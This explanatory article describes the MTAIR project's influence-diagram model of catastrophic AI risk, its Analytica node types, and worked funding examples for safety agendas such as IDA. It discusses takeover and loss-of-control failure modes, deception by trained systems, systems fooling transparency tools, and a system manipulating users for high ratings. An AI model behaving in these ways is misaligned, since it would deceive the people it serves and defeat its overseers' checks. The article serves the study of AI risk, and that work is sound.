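# Policy levers in the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project

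## What was the MTAIR project, and how is its diagram read?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project was an attempt to map the main arguments about catastrophic risk from advanced AI in one large diagram, and then to add probabilities to it. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The project team published a preliminary version of the diagram in 2021 and a summary report in June 2022. They hoped that a finished version would help with practical decisions, such as whether to invest in a given line of safety research. A lever, or intervention, is something that a funder, developer or government could change to alter the risk.

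### From a map of disagreements to a model

The project grew out of a 2019 diagram. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, posted it on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers. CHAI's short notice *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (27 August 2019) describes the post as a map of controversial hypotheses and how they relate to each other.

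Most boxes in that map held a disputed question, such as whether the first human-level AI will behave like a single agent with its own goals, or whether current machine learning techniques scale to general human ability. Arrows ran from the possible answers to further questions and to approaches to safety. For instance, someone who expects a sudden jump in AI capability has little reason to rely on fixing mistakes along the way, because the jump would leave little room to do so. The map was meant to find the cruxes, the disputed claims whose resolution would change someone's conclusion. Cottier and Shah warned that their arrows stood for evidence and loose relations, not strict implication, and that they had mapped only the part of the field that interested them.

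A reader could use their map to trace why two researchers disagreed, but it had no numbers, so the reader could not work out how much the disagreement mattered for the chance of a catastrophe.

MTAIR aimed to add more hypotheses, more recent research and, eventually, the numbers. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the work, which was first titled "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". The team had sixteen people, seven of them from the laboratory, which funded the project for one year. The other nine, including Cottier, began as volunteers. Shah gave feedback.

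David Manheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, introduced a series of eight posts on the project. After a general introduction, six posts each cover a part of the diagram: analogies and prior beliefs about intelligence, paths to advanced AI, the speed of progress once it arrives, risks from learned optimisation, the impact of safety research, and failure modes. The eighth is about elicitation, the structured process of drawing concepts, judgements or probabilities from experts. Different members wrote different posts (Cottier wrote or co-wrote three), so the level of detail varies across the model. Manheim called the model preliminary and treated readers' criticism as a form of elicitation.

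The June 2022 report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, goes through the parts of the model in the same order as the posts. Its abstract mentions an initial software implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates", though a model that can accept estimates may contain few or none. The *Preface* to a later project, AMTAIR, credits Manheim, Sam Clarke, Englander and their collaborators with showing that AI risk arguments could be formally modelled, although the manual work was arduous.

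### The two planned parts

The team divided the project into a qualitative map and a quantitative model. They started with the map, which took most of their effort up to 2021. It was meant to show how the disagreements affect one another, which proposed technical or governance programmes depend on which disagreements, and how all of this affects particular catastrophe scenarios. The team built it from a literature review, their own understanding and comments from outside researchers.

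In the second part, still mostly at the planning stage in 2021, the team meant to attach probabilities to the map. They would use data where it existed and expert estimates elsewhere, and users could replace any expert's figure with their own. The software would then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for every uncertain quantity from its probability distribution, calculates everything that depends on those values, and repeats the process many times. If a given catastrophe occurs in 12 per cent of the runs, the model's estimate of its probability is 12 per cent. The same procedure would estimate the chance that transformative AI arrives by a certain year, or that a certain approach to safety prevents a catastrophe.

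The team gave the example of someone deciding whether to pursue a particular alignment strategy (a way of making an AI system do what people intend). That person could use the model to check how the strategy's benefit changes if computer hardware improves faster than expected, or if more of the danger comes from near-term failures. In this example, the user brings the choice to the model and reads off the consequences, so the choice itself doesn't have to be part of the diagram.

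The gap that the second part was supposed to fill remains. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, and therefore hard to use for ranking mitigations or comparing policies. It also says that uncertainty in this literature mostly stays implicit in narrative and in sets of scenarios.

### Influence diagrams

MTAIR used software built around influence diagrams. An influence diagram is a graph of choices, uncertain quantities and objectives, with arrows showing which depends on which. Decision analysts developed the format in the mid-1970s, partly as an alternative to the decision tree, in which the number of branches multiplies with every variable. It has three basic types of node:

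- A decision node has a value that the decision-maker chooses. It has no probability.
- A chance node stands for an uncertain quantity or event. A probability distribution describes it, and that distribution may depend on other nodes.
- An objective node scores the outcomes, so that the options can be ranked.

A very small diagram can have one node of each type: a decision node, "fund the research or not"; a chance node, "research succeeds"; and an objective node, "catastrophe avoided". One arrow runs from the decision node to the chance node, because funding changes the odds of success. A second arrow runs from the chance node to the objective node.

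The rule for choosing is to take each option in turn, multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability under that option, and add up the products:

Expected value of an option = Σ (value of outcome × probability of outcome given the option)

The preferred option is the one with the highest total. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the research has a 30 per cent chance of success with funding and a 10 per cent chance without it, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth 100 points. If the research succeeds, the world has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the catastrophe, so success is worth 95 points on average. If it fails, the chance is 80 per cent, so failure is worth 80 points on average.

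- Fund: 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80 = 84.5
- Do not fund: 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 80 = 81.5

Funding adds three points before its cost is counted. A third arrow, from the decision straight to the objective, can represent that cost. If the cost is equivalent to one point, the funder should go ahead (83.5 against 81.5), but if it is equivalent to five, the funder should keep the money (79.5 against 81.5).

Without the decision node and the objective node, the diagram is a Bayesian network, which has only chance nodes. It still yields probabilities, and a user can set "research succeeds" to true and then to false by hand and compare the results. In the example, they differ by 15 points. That difference is the value of success, but a funder can only raise the chance of success, here by 20 percentage points. The grant is therefore worth a fifth of 15 points, or three. Treating 15 points as the value of the grant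 would overstate it fivefold.

An arrow that ends in a decision node means that the decision-maker will know the quantity at the arrow's start before choosing. For example, a funder might see the result of a pilot study before committing the full grant. The value of information is the difference between the best expected score with such an arrow and the best without it. This is the most worth giving up to learn the quantity in advance.

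### How Analytica displays a model

The team built the model in Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. In many programs a diagram is only an illustration kept beside the calculation. In Analytica it is part of the calculation, and Analytica's *Creating Lucid Influence Diagrams* promises that node types and arrows reflect the quantitative structure underneath. The shape of a node gives its class, as Analytica's *Classes of variables and other objects* sets out:

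| Class | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rectangle | A quantity the decision-maker controls directly |
| Chance | Oval | An uncertain quantity with a probability distribution |
| Objective | Hexagon | A score for the possible outcomes |
| General variable | Rounded box, thin outline | Any other quantity, often one that follows from its inputs |
| Module | Rounded box, thick outline | A smaller diagram, which may contain further modules |

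The general variable is also a placeholder. Analytica's guidance is to start with it when unsure which class a quantity belongs to, and to change the class later. A thin rounded box in an unfinished model may therefore mean that the modeller chose the general class deliberately or has not yet decided on a class.

MTAIR's guide to its diagrams describes two main kinds of node, variables and modules. Variables are mostly drawn as ovals and thin rounded boxes, and represent hypotheses, cruxes and other quantities of interest. An arrow from one variable to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second, though the first need not cause the second. The arrows never form a loop.

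MTAIR used green for programmes of safety research, whereas Analytica's *Glossary* shows decision variables as green rectangles. The MTAIR team stated that its colours had no formal meaning, so a green node in its diagrams does not necessarily represent a choice.

An alias node is a copy of a node from elsewhere in the model, and Analytica prints its name in italics. Aliases save the modeller from drawing long arrows across the page, but they can make two modules appear to influence each other, with an arrowhead at both ends, only because one contains an alias from the other. Small arrowheads at the edge of a node, with no line attached, show that it has inputs or outputs outside the module on display. Clicking an arrowhead in Analytica lists them, but a reader of the published images has to find them in the text.

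Small square nodes stand for AND, OR and NOT. For example, one part of the model estimates when advanced AI will arrive. Several technical approaches might produce it, so they meet in an OR, and the model takes the date of the first to succeed. Each approach needs both adequate software and adequate hardware, so these meet in an AND, and the model takes the later of the two dates. The team pointed out that both operations bias the result. The earliest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too early, and the latest is likely to be too late. The team did not know which bias was larger and corrected for neither.

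### The top-level diagram

The model centres on the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans do. Either a single system or a large collection of specialised systems working together could qualify. The standard is still demanding, because the tasks include those of managers, scientists and company founders, who have to deal with unpredictable people and surroundings. The team preferred "HLMI" to "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level machine intelligence" because many readers take those terms to imply something about how such a system would work. They regarded HLMI as a precursor of transformative AI and a likely cause of it.

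Most boxes in the top-level diagram are modules, and the diagram reads roughly from left to right. The inputs are on the left, in blue. *Hardware Progression* divides a project's likely budget by the price of computation to estimate how much computing power it could afford each year. *AI Progression & Requirements* covers when HLMI might arrive and what kind it would be. There are also modules for neuroscience and a race to HLMI. *Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence* contains arguments from precedents such as human evolution, and people on both sides of the later disputes rely on these arguments.

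The middle of the diagram, mostly in orange, contains the intermediate hypotheses. Some concern the route to HLMI, and others concern takeoff, which is the speed and smoothness of progress around and after HLMI's arrival. Another module covers mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. In the team's example of how these disputes connect, whether HLMI will act as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed is a separate dispute, and the answer partly determines how likely a very fast takeoff is, which affects the chance of catastrophe.

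The safety agendas, shown in green along the top, are named programmes of technical research meant to reduce the risk. They affect the node *Misaligned HLMI*, which represents HLMI being developed without being aligned either beforehand or by later correction. The model has an orange module for each way of avoiding this. In *HLMI aligned ahead of time*, researchers solve the problem before the system exists. They have to specify the right objective (outer alignment), make sure the trained system pursues it (inner alignment) and, if necessary, do more basic theoretical work first. In *Correct course as we go*, people fix faults as they appear, which is much easier if the system is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. This second module has almost the same name as a box in Cottier and Shah's map and depends on the same disputed question of how much time there will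 be for trial and error.

The inputs on the left affect these modules in more than one way. If hardware improves quickly, HLMI may arrive sooner, which would give the safety agendas fewer years to succeed. The kind of HLMI that arrives also affects which agendas are needed.

The bottom right of the diagram shows the conditions for failure in yellow and the failure modes, which are the model's main outputs, in red. *Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI* covers cases in which one HLMI, or a coalition, gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, and causes an existential catastrophe. *Loss of Control* covers cases in which nobody gains such a lead and human influence over events declines gradually or collapses. The team did not model the catastrophes themselves because they could unfold in too many ways. Each red module instead represents a point of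 no return, a state of the world from which an existential catastrophe is very likely.

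## Which interventions did the model contain, and were any of them decision nodes?

Most of the interventions in the published model were safety research programmes, which the model represented as uncertain events (the research either succeeds in time or does not). One node, *Investment*, may have represented a choice about funding, but the evidence for this comes from the software's maker and doesn't establish that the model had a working decision node.

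### The levers in the diagrams and text

In their plan, the team reserved the color green for "different proposed technical or governance agendas". The green modules they later described contained technical research. They discussed three approaches, or "perhaps two and a half" by their own count.

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training very capable systems under human supervision. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system (amplification). Developers then train a new system to give the same answers using less computation (distillation), and the cycle repeats with the new system as the assistant.

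The second approach was foundational research, of which the team modelled only the highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). HRAD was an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of how a trustworthy agent should reason and decide. Transparency research, the "half" approach, develops tools for seeing how a trained system arrives at its outputs.

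The table also includes levers from elsewhere in the model, often conditions that a government or developer could influence but that the team treated as things to forecast.

| Lever | How the model represented it | How complete the team said it was |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in safety research | A green node in the overview diagram, which Lumina describes as a choice; also an "investment effect" on the timing of IDA research | No separate assessment |
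| IDA | Uncertain research success | The main worked example, with major uncertainties still open |
| Foundational research (HRAD) | Uncertain research success | A "simpler substitute" until the team could model the dispute about its value |
| Synthesised utility function (a formal statement of human preferences for an AI system to pursue) | Uncertain research success, feeding *HLMI aligned ahead of time* | Included for simplicity, with room for other agendas beside it |
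| Transparency | A few nodes on deception in the mesa-optimisation module | Needed more work; the model's structure did not suit it |
| Safety approaches not yet invented | Uncertain research success, by way of new insights or a paradigm shift in AI | Less concrete than existing agendas; needed more work |
| A recognised warning that HLMI is near | Background condition that gives safety research extra time | No separate assessment |
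| Keeping HLMI corrigible | Intermediate condition, which success in IDA would bring about | No separate assessment |
| The race to HLMI | Background condition | Preliminary, like the whole model |
| Spending on computing hardware | Background condition | Preliminary, like the whole model |
| An agreement never to build HLMI | Not represented | Acknowledged as missing |

The team called the part of the model covering safety agendas "much more of a work in progress than others" and said that it loosely modelled a few aspects of the agendas. This was partly because, for many agendas, nobody in the field had clearly explained how the research was supposed to reduce the risk.

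The team chose IDA as their main example because its proponents had published more detail than most about the work and its assumptions about AI progress. They were still unsure what success would mean. They defined it as a clear, vetted procedure for aligning the intentions of an actual HLMI, although IDA seemed to address outer alignment and not necessarily inner alignment. They also did not know how to represent partial success, such as an insight that falls short of the agenda's goal but helps another agenda. This is a serious gap for a funder, since a single grant is much more likely to produce such an insight than a complete solution.

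HRAD was even harder to map because researchers did not agree on what the dispute over its value was about. The team described three possible accounts of the core dispute and asked for comments, but the discussion produced no consensus. The published HRAD module therefore leaves out most of the dispute.

Transparency did not fit the model because each agenda had a largely separate path to impact, while transparency tools are often a component of other approaches. For example, they can help a supervisor inspect a system, and the findings can then shape further training. The team did add nodes to the mesa-optimisation module for using these tools to detect deception by a trained system and to train systems so that deception does not arise. A full treatment would have needed arrows from transparency into several other agendas.

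### Agendas without a module

The team said they had not yet modelled several other agendas and strategies. Some were difficult to add because little had been written about how they would reduce the risk or what success would look like.

A catalogue that the team recommended gives an idea of how much technical work lay outside the modules. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared eleven ways of building a safe system with the machine learning methods of the time. He judged each on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness: whether developers could afford to train the system, and whether it would perform as well as less safe alternatives. Several of his proposals have no counterpart among the three approaches that the MTAIR team described:

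- In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges which is right.
- In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people to evaluate work that is too difficult for them to evaluate alone, and those evaluations train the next system.
- Microscope AI would have people study what a trained system has learned, without letting it act in the world.
- STEM AI would confine a system to scientific and technical problems, so that it learns little about people.

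These are gaps relative to Hubinger's catalogue, and the team's own list of omissions may have differed. The comparison also shows that the IDA module was coarse. Five of the eleven proposals are versions of amplification, and two of those use the same kind of amplification with different safeguards. One adds intermittent oversight, and the other adds relaxed adversarial training, which searches for situations in which a system would behave unacceptably and trains against them. A funder choosing between these two would have found a single node for both, *IDA research successful*.

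The team asked researchers to state the cruxes for their own agendas and wrote up an imaginary agenda as an example. One researcher replied by describing work on "brain-like" AI. He said the work would be useful mainly if human intelligence runs on fairly simple learning algorithms and people build HLMI by rediscovering those algorithms before any other route succeeds. He considered the timing less important.

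His reply raises two difficulties for a node that represents research success. He would have counted proof that no safe design of this type exists as a success, because people could then discourage that line of development, but a node that is true only when researchers find an alignment procedure would record it as failure. He also doubted that the relative odds of brain-like AI and systems resembling current machine learning mattered much for deciding what to do, since he thought people should prepare for both.

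### The Investment node

The most direct evidence for a decision node is *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by Lumina, the maker of Analytica. It reproduces the overview diagram and describes the green *Investment* node at the top as "the decision on what kind of research to fund". The aim is to fund the research most likely to prevent catastrophe and produce HLMI aligned with human objectives.

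Lumina was in a good position to know, because its chief executive, Max Henrion, and its chief technology officer, Lonnie Chrisman, worked with Aryeh Englander on the attempt to quantify parts of the model. But the case study is also publicity for the software, and it describes what the node depicts without giving its class in Analytica. A modeller can draw a funding choice as a decision node with a list of options, a general variable that holds an assumed budget, or a module containing further nodes. Most boxes in the overview diagram were modules. The node's colour does not settle its class, because green is both Analytica's standard colour for decisions and the MTAIR team's colour for research agendas.

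The team's descriptions give little sign that the model represented interventions as choices. Their guide names variables and modules as the two "primary" types of node, which leaves room for others, but it mentions no decisions. In the IDA module, investment and randomness together determine when the research will be ready. A decision further upstream could set the investment, but the team's account names no options, such as funding IDA instead of HRAD or doubling a budget. The abstract of *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* says the part on safety research is meant to help understand "whether and how research could be useful", a question that can be answered without representing anyone's choice.

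A later description weakly supports the same conclusion. *Research Proposal*, a funding plan for the successor project AMTAIR, says that MTAIR produced a "structured Bayesian network model" that included potential interventions. Bayesian networks contain only chance nodes, so read literally, this means the interventions were chance nodes. But the proposal's wording is not reliable, since it also credits MTAIR with quantifying uncertainty, which the team had mostly not yet done in 2021. The proposal's list of questions for AMTAIR is more informative. It includes how to represent policy interventions within causal models, so the proposal evidently does not treat MTAIR as having supplied a method that AMTAIR could simply adopt.

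The model file would show whether *Investment* was a decision node, because Analytica records the class of every node. In 2021 the team hoped to release the files once the series of posts was complete, at least to people who asked. Anyone with the file could check the node's class and whether it has options in the free edition of Analytica, which opens and runs models of any size. Without that check, it is reasonable to conclude that *Investment* represented a lever and that Lumina understood it as a decision, but no description by the MTAIR team confirms that it worked as one.

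### Why the type of node matters

Suppose that *Investment* is a chance node, with a 40 per cent probability of a large research budget and a 60 per cent probability of a small one. Suppose also that catastrophe has a probability of 18 per cent with the large budget and 22 per cent with the small one (all figures in this part are invented). The model then reports a single probability:

0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 22 = 20.4 per cent

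This forecast includes a guess about what funders will do, so it isn't the result of either budget. If *Investment* is a decision node, the model gives 18 per cent for one option and 22 per cent for the other, and a funder can weigh the difference of four percentage points against the extra cost.

A decision node can also show that options compete. Money spent on IDA is not available for HRAD, and a single node with the options "all to IDA", "all to HRAD" and "half to each" makes this explicit. If the model instead has separate nodes for the success of each agenda, a user could set both to true and get an encouraging result that would require more money than is available.

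An analyst can study an intervention without a decision node by changing a chance node by hand, but the result depends on how the change is made. In a hypothetical simulation of 1,000 runs, HLMI arrives early in half and late in half. Research succeeds in 10 per cent of the early runs and 50 per cent of the late ones, because late arrival leaves more time for it. When research fails, catastrophe follows in 40 per cent of early runs and 20 per cent of late ones. Successful research halves both rates.

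One way to estimate the value of success is to sort the finished runs:

| | Runs | Catastrophes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research succeeded | 300 (50 early, 250 late) | 35 | 11.7% |
| Research failed | 700 (450 early, 250 late) | 230 | 32.9% |

The risk is about 21 percentage points lower in the runs where the research succeeds, but part of that difference comes from the timing of HLMI. Most of those runs are ones in which HLMI arrives late, and late arrival is safer in this example whether or not the research succeeds. The other way to measure the effect is to fix the research node at "succeeds" for all 1,000 runs and then at "fails" for all of them, leaving the arrival dates alone. The rates are then 15 and 30 per cent, so success itself lowers the risk by 15 points.

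*Research Proposal* also distinguishes correlations that only predict an outcome from causal relationships that people can use to change it. This distinction mattered especially for MTAIR because the team did not require its arrows to be causal. Fixing a node by hand gives the effect of an intervention only if the arrows leading out of it represent causes, so someone would have had to check this for each lever. Adding a decision node would have required the modellers to specify what the decision-maker could do and which quantities the action would change, but the arrows would still have needed checking.

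## How did the model turn research funding into research success?

The team described the effect of funding only for iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In that module, more investment makes the research finish sooner. To succeed, the research must finish before HLMI arrives, the method must be competitive with other ways of building HLMI, and its training objective must be one that only well-intentioned systems can satisfy perfectly. The team described no effect of investment on the last two conditions, which limits what a grant can achieve.

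### How IDA trains a system

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method as a way to train AI on tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge alone. For example, to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, a person splits the question into smaller ones, gives them to copies of the current system, and combines their answers. Developers then train the system on the combined answer.

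At first the system answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer without help. Once it handles simple questions, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns. If all goes well, the final system gives roughly the answers that a very large team of copies of the person would give. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model generates the training data.

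Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The system learned all five almost as quickly as a comparison system that learned from the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions instead of a person, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can break down real problems this way, as the paper acknowledges.

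*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also represents IDA as an influence diagram, but it models the training process, with nodes for the hard question, the simpler questions, the answers and the successive systems. MTAIR's module covers the research programme, and its nodes concern whether researchers will have a working version of IDA in time.

### The race between the research and HLMI

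The timing part of the module compares when HLMI arrives with when the IDA research is ready, and the research has to be ready first. *Timeline: HLMI by year X* gives the probability that HLMI exists by any given year, and *IDA research sufficient by year X* gives the probability that the research is sufficient by then.

When the research is ready depends on *Investment effect*, through which funding enters the model, and on randomness, since nobody can predict exactly how long research will take. The team then adjusted the date with a node called *Extra time*, for the possibility that people recognise a "fire alarm" for HLMI, a warning that it is near. Such a warning could speed up safety research in the remaining years by giving researchers new insight or more resources. Despite its name, the node does not delay HLMI.

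In the model, research either succeeds by being ready before HLMI arrives or fails, so the effects of money and a warning can depend on each other. Suppose that in one run of the simulation, HLMI arrives in 2045 and the research would be ready in 2048 on the current budget. A larger budget saves two years, and a warning saves another two. Either one alone makes the research ready in 2046, which is too late, but both together make it ready in 2044, a year before HLMI.

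A user would also have to avoid counting the same money twice. One effect of a warning is that funders give more, and that money could appear under both *Extra time* and *Investment effect*.

To fill in *Investment effect*, someone has to estimate how much sooner the research would finish with a larger budget. In the team's imaginary agenda, the researchers estimate a 5 per cent chance of a viable procedure within five years and 10 per cent within twenty, given current resources. With more resources, the chances rise to 20 and 30 per cent. On these numbers, the research is more likely to succeed in five well-funded years than in twenty at the current budget, which would matter a great deal to a funder who expects HLMI soon.

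The team had few real figures like these. They were "particularly unsure" how to think about the time an agenda needs, and asked readers for estimates. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, a problem raised in the exchange about brain-like AI. If an agenda is useful only when developers take a certain technical route to HLMI, its chance of being ready in time depends more on progress along that route than on the date.

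In a comment on the series, Englander wrote that users could already enter such numbers and get updated results, but that the team had not yet started the formal elicitation.

### Competitiveness and the training objective

Winning the race isn't enough if developers have a strong reason to use something else. The team divided competitiveness into three conditions, all of them necessary:

- *Not prohibitively expensive to train*: developers can afford to produce the system.
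- *Competitive at runtime*: the finished system is not too slow or costly to use.
- Scaling through teamwork: a group of aligned agents can outdo any one of them, and adding more helpers keeps improving the answers, without a ceiling.

Experiments by Christiano and colleagues gave encouraging results on how much computation and data IDA needs for training. IDA needed about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training, and modestly more training steps. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the comparison system needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more examples, but they also expect that learning to split a problem will usually still take fewer resources than learning to solve it directly.

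The cost of using the system is also less of a worry than the training procedure might suggest, because the team of copies exists only during training. The finished system answers in one go, possibly by a quite different method. It is still unclear how much of the team's ability the finished system retains.

The experiments provide the least evidence on the third condition, which is that a group of copies must be able to solve problems that one copy cannot, at every level of difficulty, for IDA to keep improving. The five artificial tasks had this property by design. Someone who doubts that scientific or political judgement can be broken into separate questions will give this node a low probability, and good results on training cost should not change that estimate.

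The last requirement is that IDA be "outer aligned at optimum", meaning that every system that scores perfectly on the training objective is at least trying to do what people want. This requirement responds to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings. Pushing the score higher is less dangerous if a system can't score perfectly without trying to do what people want.

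Whether IDA meets this standard depends on the version. Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought moved from training the system to imitate the assisted person towards training it on that person's approval. A system that imitates perfectly and a system that earns the most approval may behave differently, but the module has one node for both. The definition is also open to dispute, as one critic argued that no training objective meets it except those on which no system can perform optimally. Someone who accepts this argument would have to set the node to zero, and IDA would then fail in every run of the model, whatever its budget.

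### What more money buys: a worked example

The module's logic comes to a short formula if the three requirements are independent of one another:

P(success) = P(research wins the race) × P(competitive) × P(outer aligned at optimum)

All the numbers in this example are invented. HLMI arrives in 2035, 2045 or 2060, and extra funding raises the chance that the research is ready by each date.

| HLMI arrives in | Probability | Research ready, current funding | Research ready, more funding |
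|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2045 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2060 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

To get the chance of winning the race, multiply the probability of each arrival date by the chance that the research is ready by then, and add the results:

- Current funding: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.34
- More funding: 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.48

Now suppose that IDA has a 0.5 chance of being competitive and a 0.6 chance of being outer aligned at optimum:

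- Current funding: 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.102
- More funding: 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.144

The funding raises the chance that the research finishes first by 14 percentage points but raises the chance of success by only 4.2 points, because success also depends on conditions that funding does not affect. Even a budget large enough to guarantee that the research finishes first would raise the chance of success only to 0.30.

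Three independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.8, give a competitiveness of about 0.5, so that value is not especially pessimistic. The more necessary conditions a modeller includes, the lower the result tends to be, even when each condition looks likely by itself.

A grant could also pay for work on making IDA cheaper to train. If that work raised competitiveness from 0.5 to 0.7 and did not change the timing, success would rise from 0.102 to 0.143, almost exactly as much as with the faster research. To let a funder compare these two uses of the money, the module would need a second arrow, from investment to competitiveness.

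The assumption of independence is also doubtful. For example, a later HLMI would leave more time to reduce the method's cost. Suppose competitiveness is 0.3 if HLMI arrives in 2035, 0.4 in 2045 and 0.7 in 2060, which still averages 0.5. The chance of success is then about 0.116 with current funding and 0.160 with more. Both figures are higher than before, but the gain from funding is almost the same, at 4.3 percentage points. In this example, a funder who wrongly assumed independence would misjudge IDA's chance of success more than the value of the grant. Other figures could give a different result, so a user of the model would need to check.

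*IDA research successful* then feeds into the part of the model on whether HLMI is corrigible, and through it affects the chance of catastrophe.

### The simpler module for agent design

The module for highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), the attempt at a mathematical theory of trustworthy agents, also represents a race between research and the arrival of HLMI. Besides timing, it includes one node for whether such a theory is possible and another for how difficult it would be to find. The distinction matters to funders because money can speed up difficult research but can't help if the theory is impossible. The module's result goes directly into *HLMI aligned ahead of time*.

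The team regarded this structure as a stand-in, since the unresolved dispute about HRAD affects where the research belongs in the diagram. There are several cases for the work:

- Incidental utility: HRAD improves understanding of some topics that matter for safety, whether or not it is the most important agenda. This would call for weak arrows from HRAD to many other nodes.
- Deconfusion: researchers have no hope of aligning advanced AI until they are less confused about what an agent is. HRAD, or something that does the same job, would then be a precondition for every other agenda, including IDA.
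- Precise specification: the understanding that researchers need has to take the form of a more precise theory of rationality or agency. This is a narrower version of deconfusion and sets a higher bar for success.

The choice among these cases can also change other agendas' chances of success. If IDA could succeed only after deconfusion, and deconfusion had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, IDA's chance of success in the funded example would fall from 14.4 to about 4.3 per cent. A module that gives HRAD its own path to success cannot represent this dependence.

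Part of the disagreement is about what advanced AI systems will be like. Some researchers expect them to resemble ideal reasoners, with consistent beliefs and goals that a precise theory could describe. Others think that even a very capable system could be a loose collection of parts, as people are, and that "beliefs" would describe it only roughly. In that case, a theory of ideal agents might be mathematically correct but of little use for the systems people build. The possibility and difficulty nodes leave out this outcome.

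### Why transparency did not fit

Separate paths suit an agenda that delivers a complete procedure for building an aligned system. Transparency research does not promise one, so the team drew on claims by Chris Olah, a leading researcher in the field, about how transparency tools might help. The tools could reveal that a system is dangerous in time for developers to try again. Developers could also use them to learn how systems fail and improve later designs. A supervisor could use them to give feedback on both a system's answer and how the system reached it. Careful study could show how much remains unexplained and so make people more concerned about HLMI. Useful tools might also encourage the wider machine learning community to put more value on understanding what it builds.

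These effects belong in different parts of the diagram. Better feedback during training would strengthen IDA and similar methods. Greater concern about HLMI would bring more people and money into safety research, much like the warning in *Extra time*. A single node for successful transparency research, with its own arrow to aligned HLMI, would leave out most of these effects. It could also show the tools contributing to aligned HLMI when nobody has a sound training method to use them with.

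The IDA module also had a gap because it covers outer alignment, whereas transparency is especially relevant to inner alignment. One researcher who replied to the team judged transparency likely to be the best available resource for inner alignment across a wide range of methods. He also found that the most promising scenarios relied on nearly perfect tools, which the field had barely begun to develop. The team put its nodes on detecting and avoiding deception in the mesa-optimisation module, so a user who looked only at the IDA module would not see transparency's contribution to inner alignment.

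There was also disagreement about whether the tools would work at all. The team listed four cruxes and had not yet built them into the model:

- Researchers may never work out what it means to understand a system well enough to rule out deception, and a system might learn to fool the tools.
- Using the tools could make the remaining flaws harder to see, and so do net harm.
- The tools may not keep up as systems grow larger and use concepts unfamiliar to people.
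- Methods developed for one kind of system may not transfer to another, for example from image recognition to language models.

The third crux links transparency back to IDA. If the problem is the amount of human labour needed, a supervisor with AI assistants might inspect systems too large for people to inspect alone. Each agenda might then need the other, so the arrows between them would form a loop, which the model did not allow. A modeller would have to split the work into stages, with early tools helping to train an assistant that then helps to build later tools.

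### Unclear theories of change

Many of these difficulties came from the research agendas themselves. A theory of change is an account of how a piece of work is supposed to lead to the intended result. The team wanted to know four things about any agenda:

- What would success look like, which part of the alignment problem would it solve, and how would that reduce the risk?
- What does the agenda assume about how AI will develop, and does it depend on a particular kind of AI?
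- How long will the research take, and how much does that depend on money or on support from others?
- What happens if the research only partly succeeds, and does it affect other safety agendas or speed up AI in general?

For many agendas, these questions had no published answers. This can greatly affect a funding estimate. In the invented example, IDA fails 85.6 per cent of the time even with more funding. The module gives all of these failures the same value, so it undervalues the grant if partial results are common and useful.

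Spillovers to AI capabilities work in the other direction, because research on IDA could also bring HLMI closer. Christiano and colleagues' first reason for wanting to train AI on tasks that people can't judge was that AI systems could then perform new tasks, and their second was safety. Suppose the extra funding changes the probabilities of HLMI arriving in 2035, 2045 and 2060 from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance of winning the race with more funding then falls from 0.48 to 0.435, and the chance of success from 0.144 to about 0.131. The grant still helps, but its benefit is about a third smaller. A modeller could capture this by adding an arrow from investment to the HLMI timeline, but would need some basis for the size of the effect.

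The team thought that clearer accounts would also help researchers steer their own work better, funders compare agendas, and newcomers see which problems nobody was working on. One participant in the discussion thought there might be enough resources to pursue several approaches with worthwhile expected returns. A model meant to guide such a portfolio would have to show which agendas fail for the same reasons.

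### The agendas by 2026

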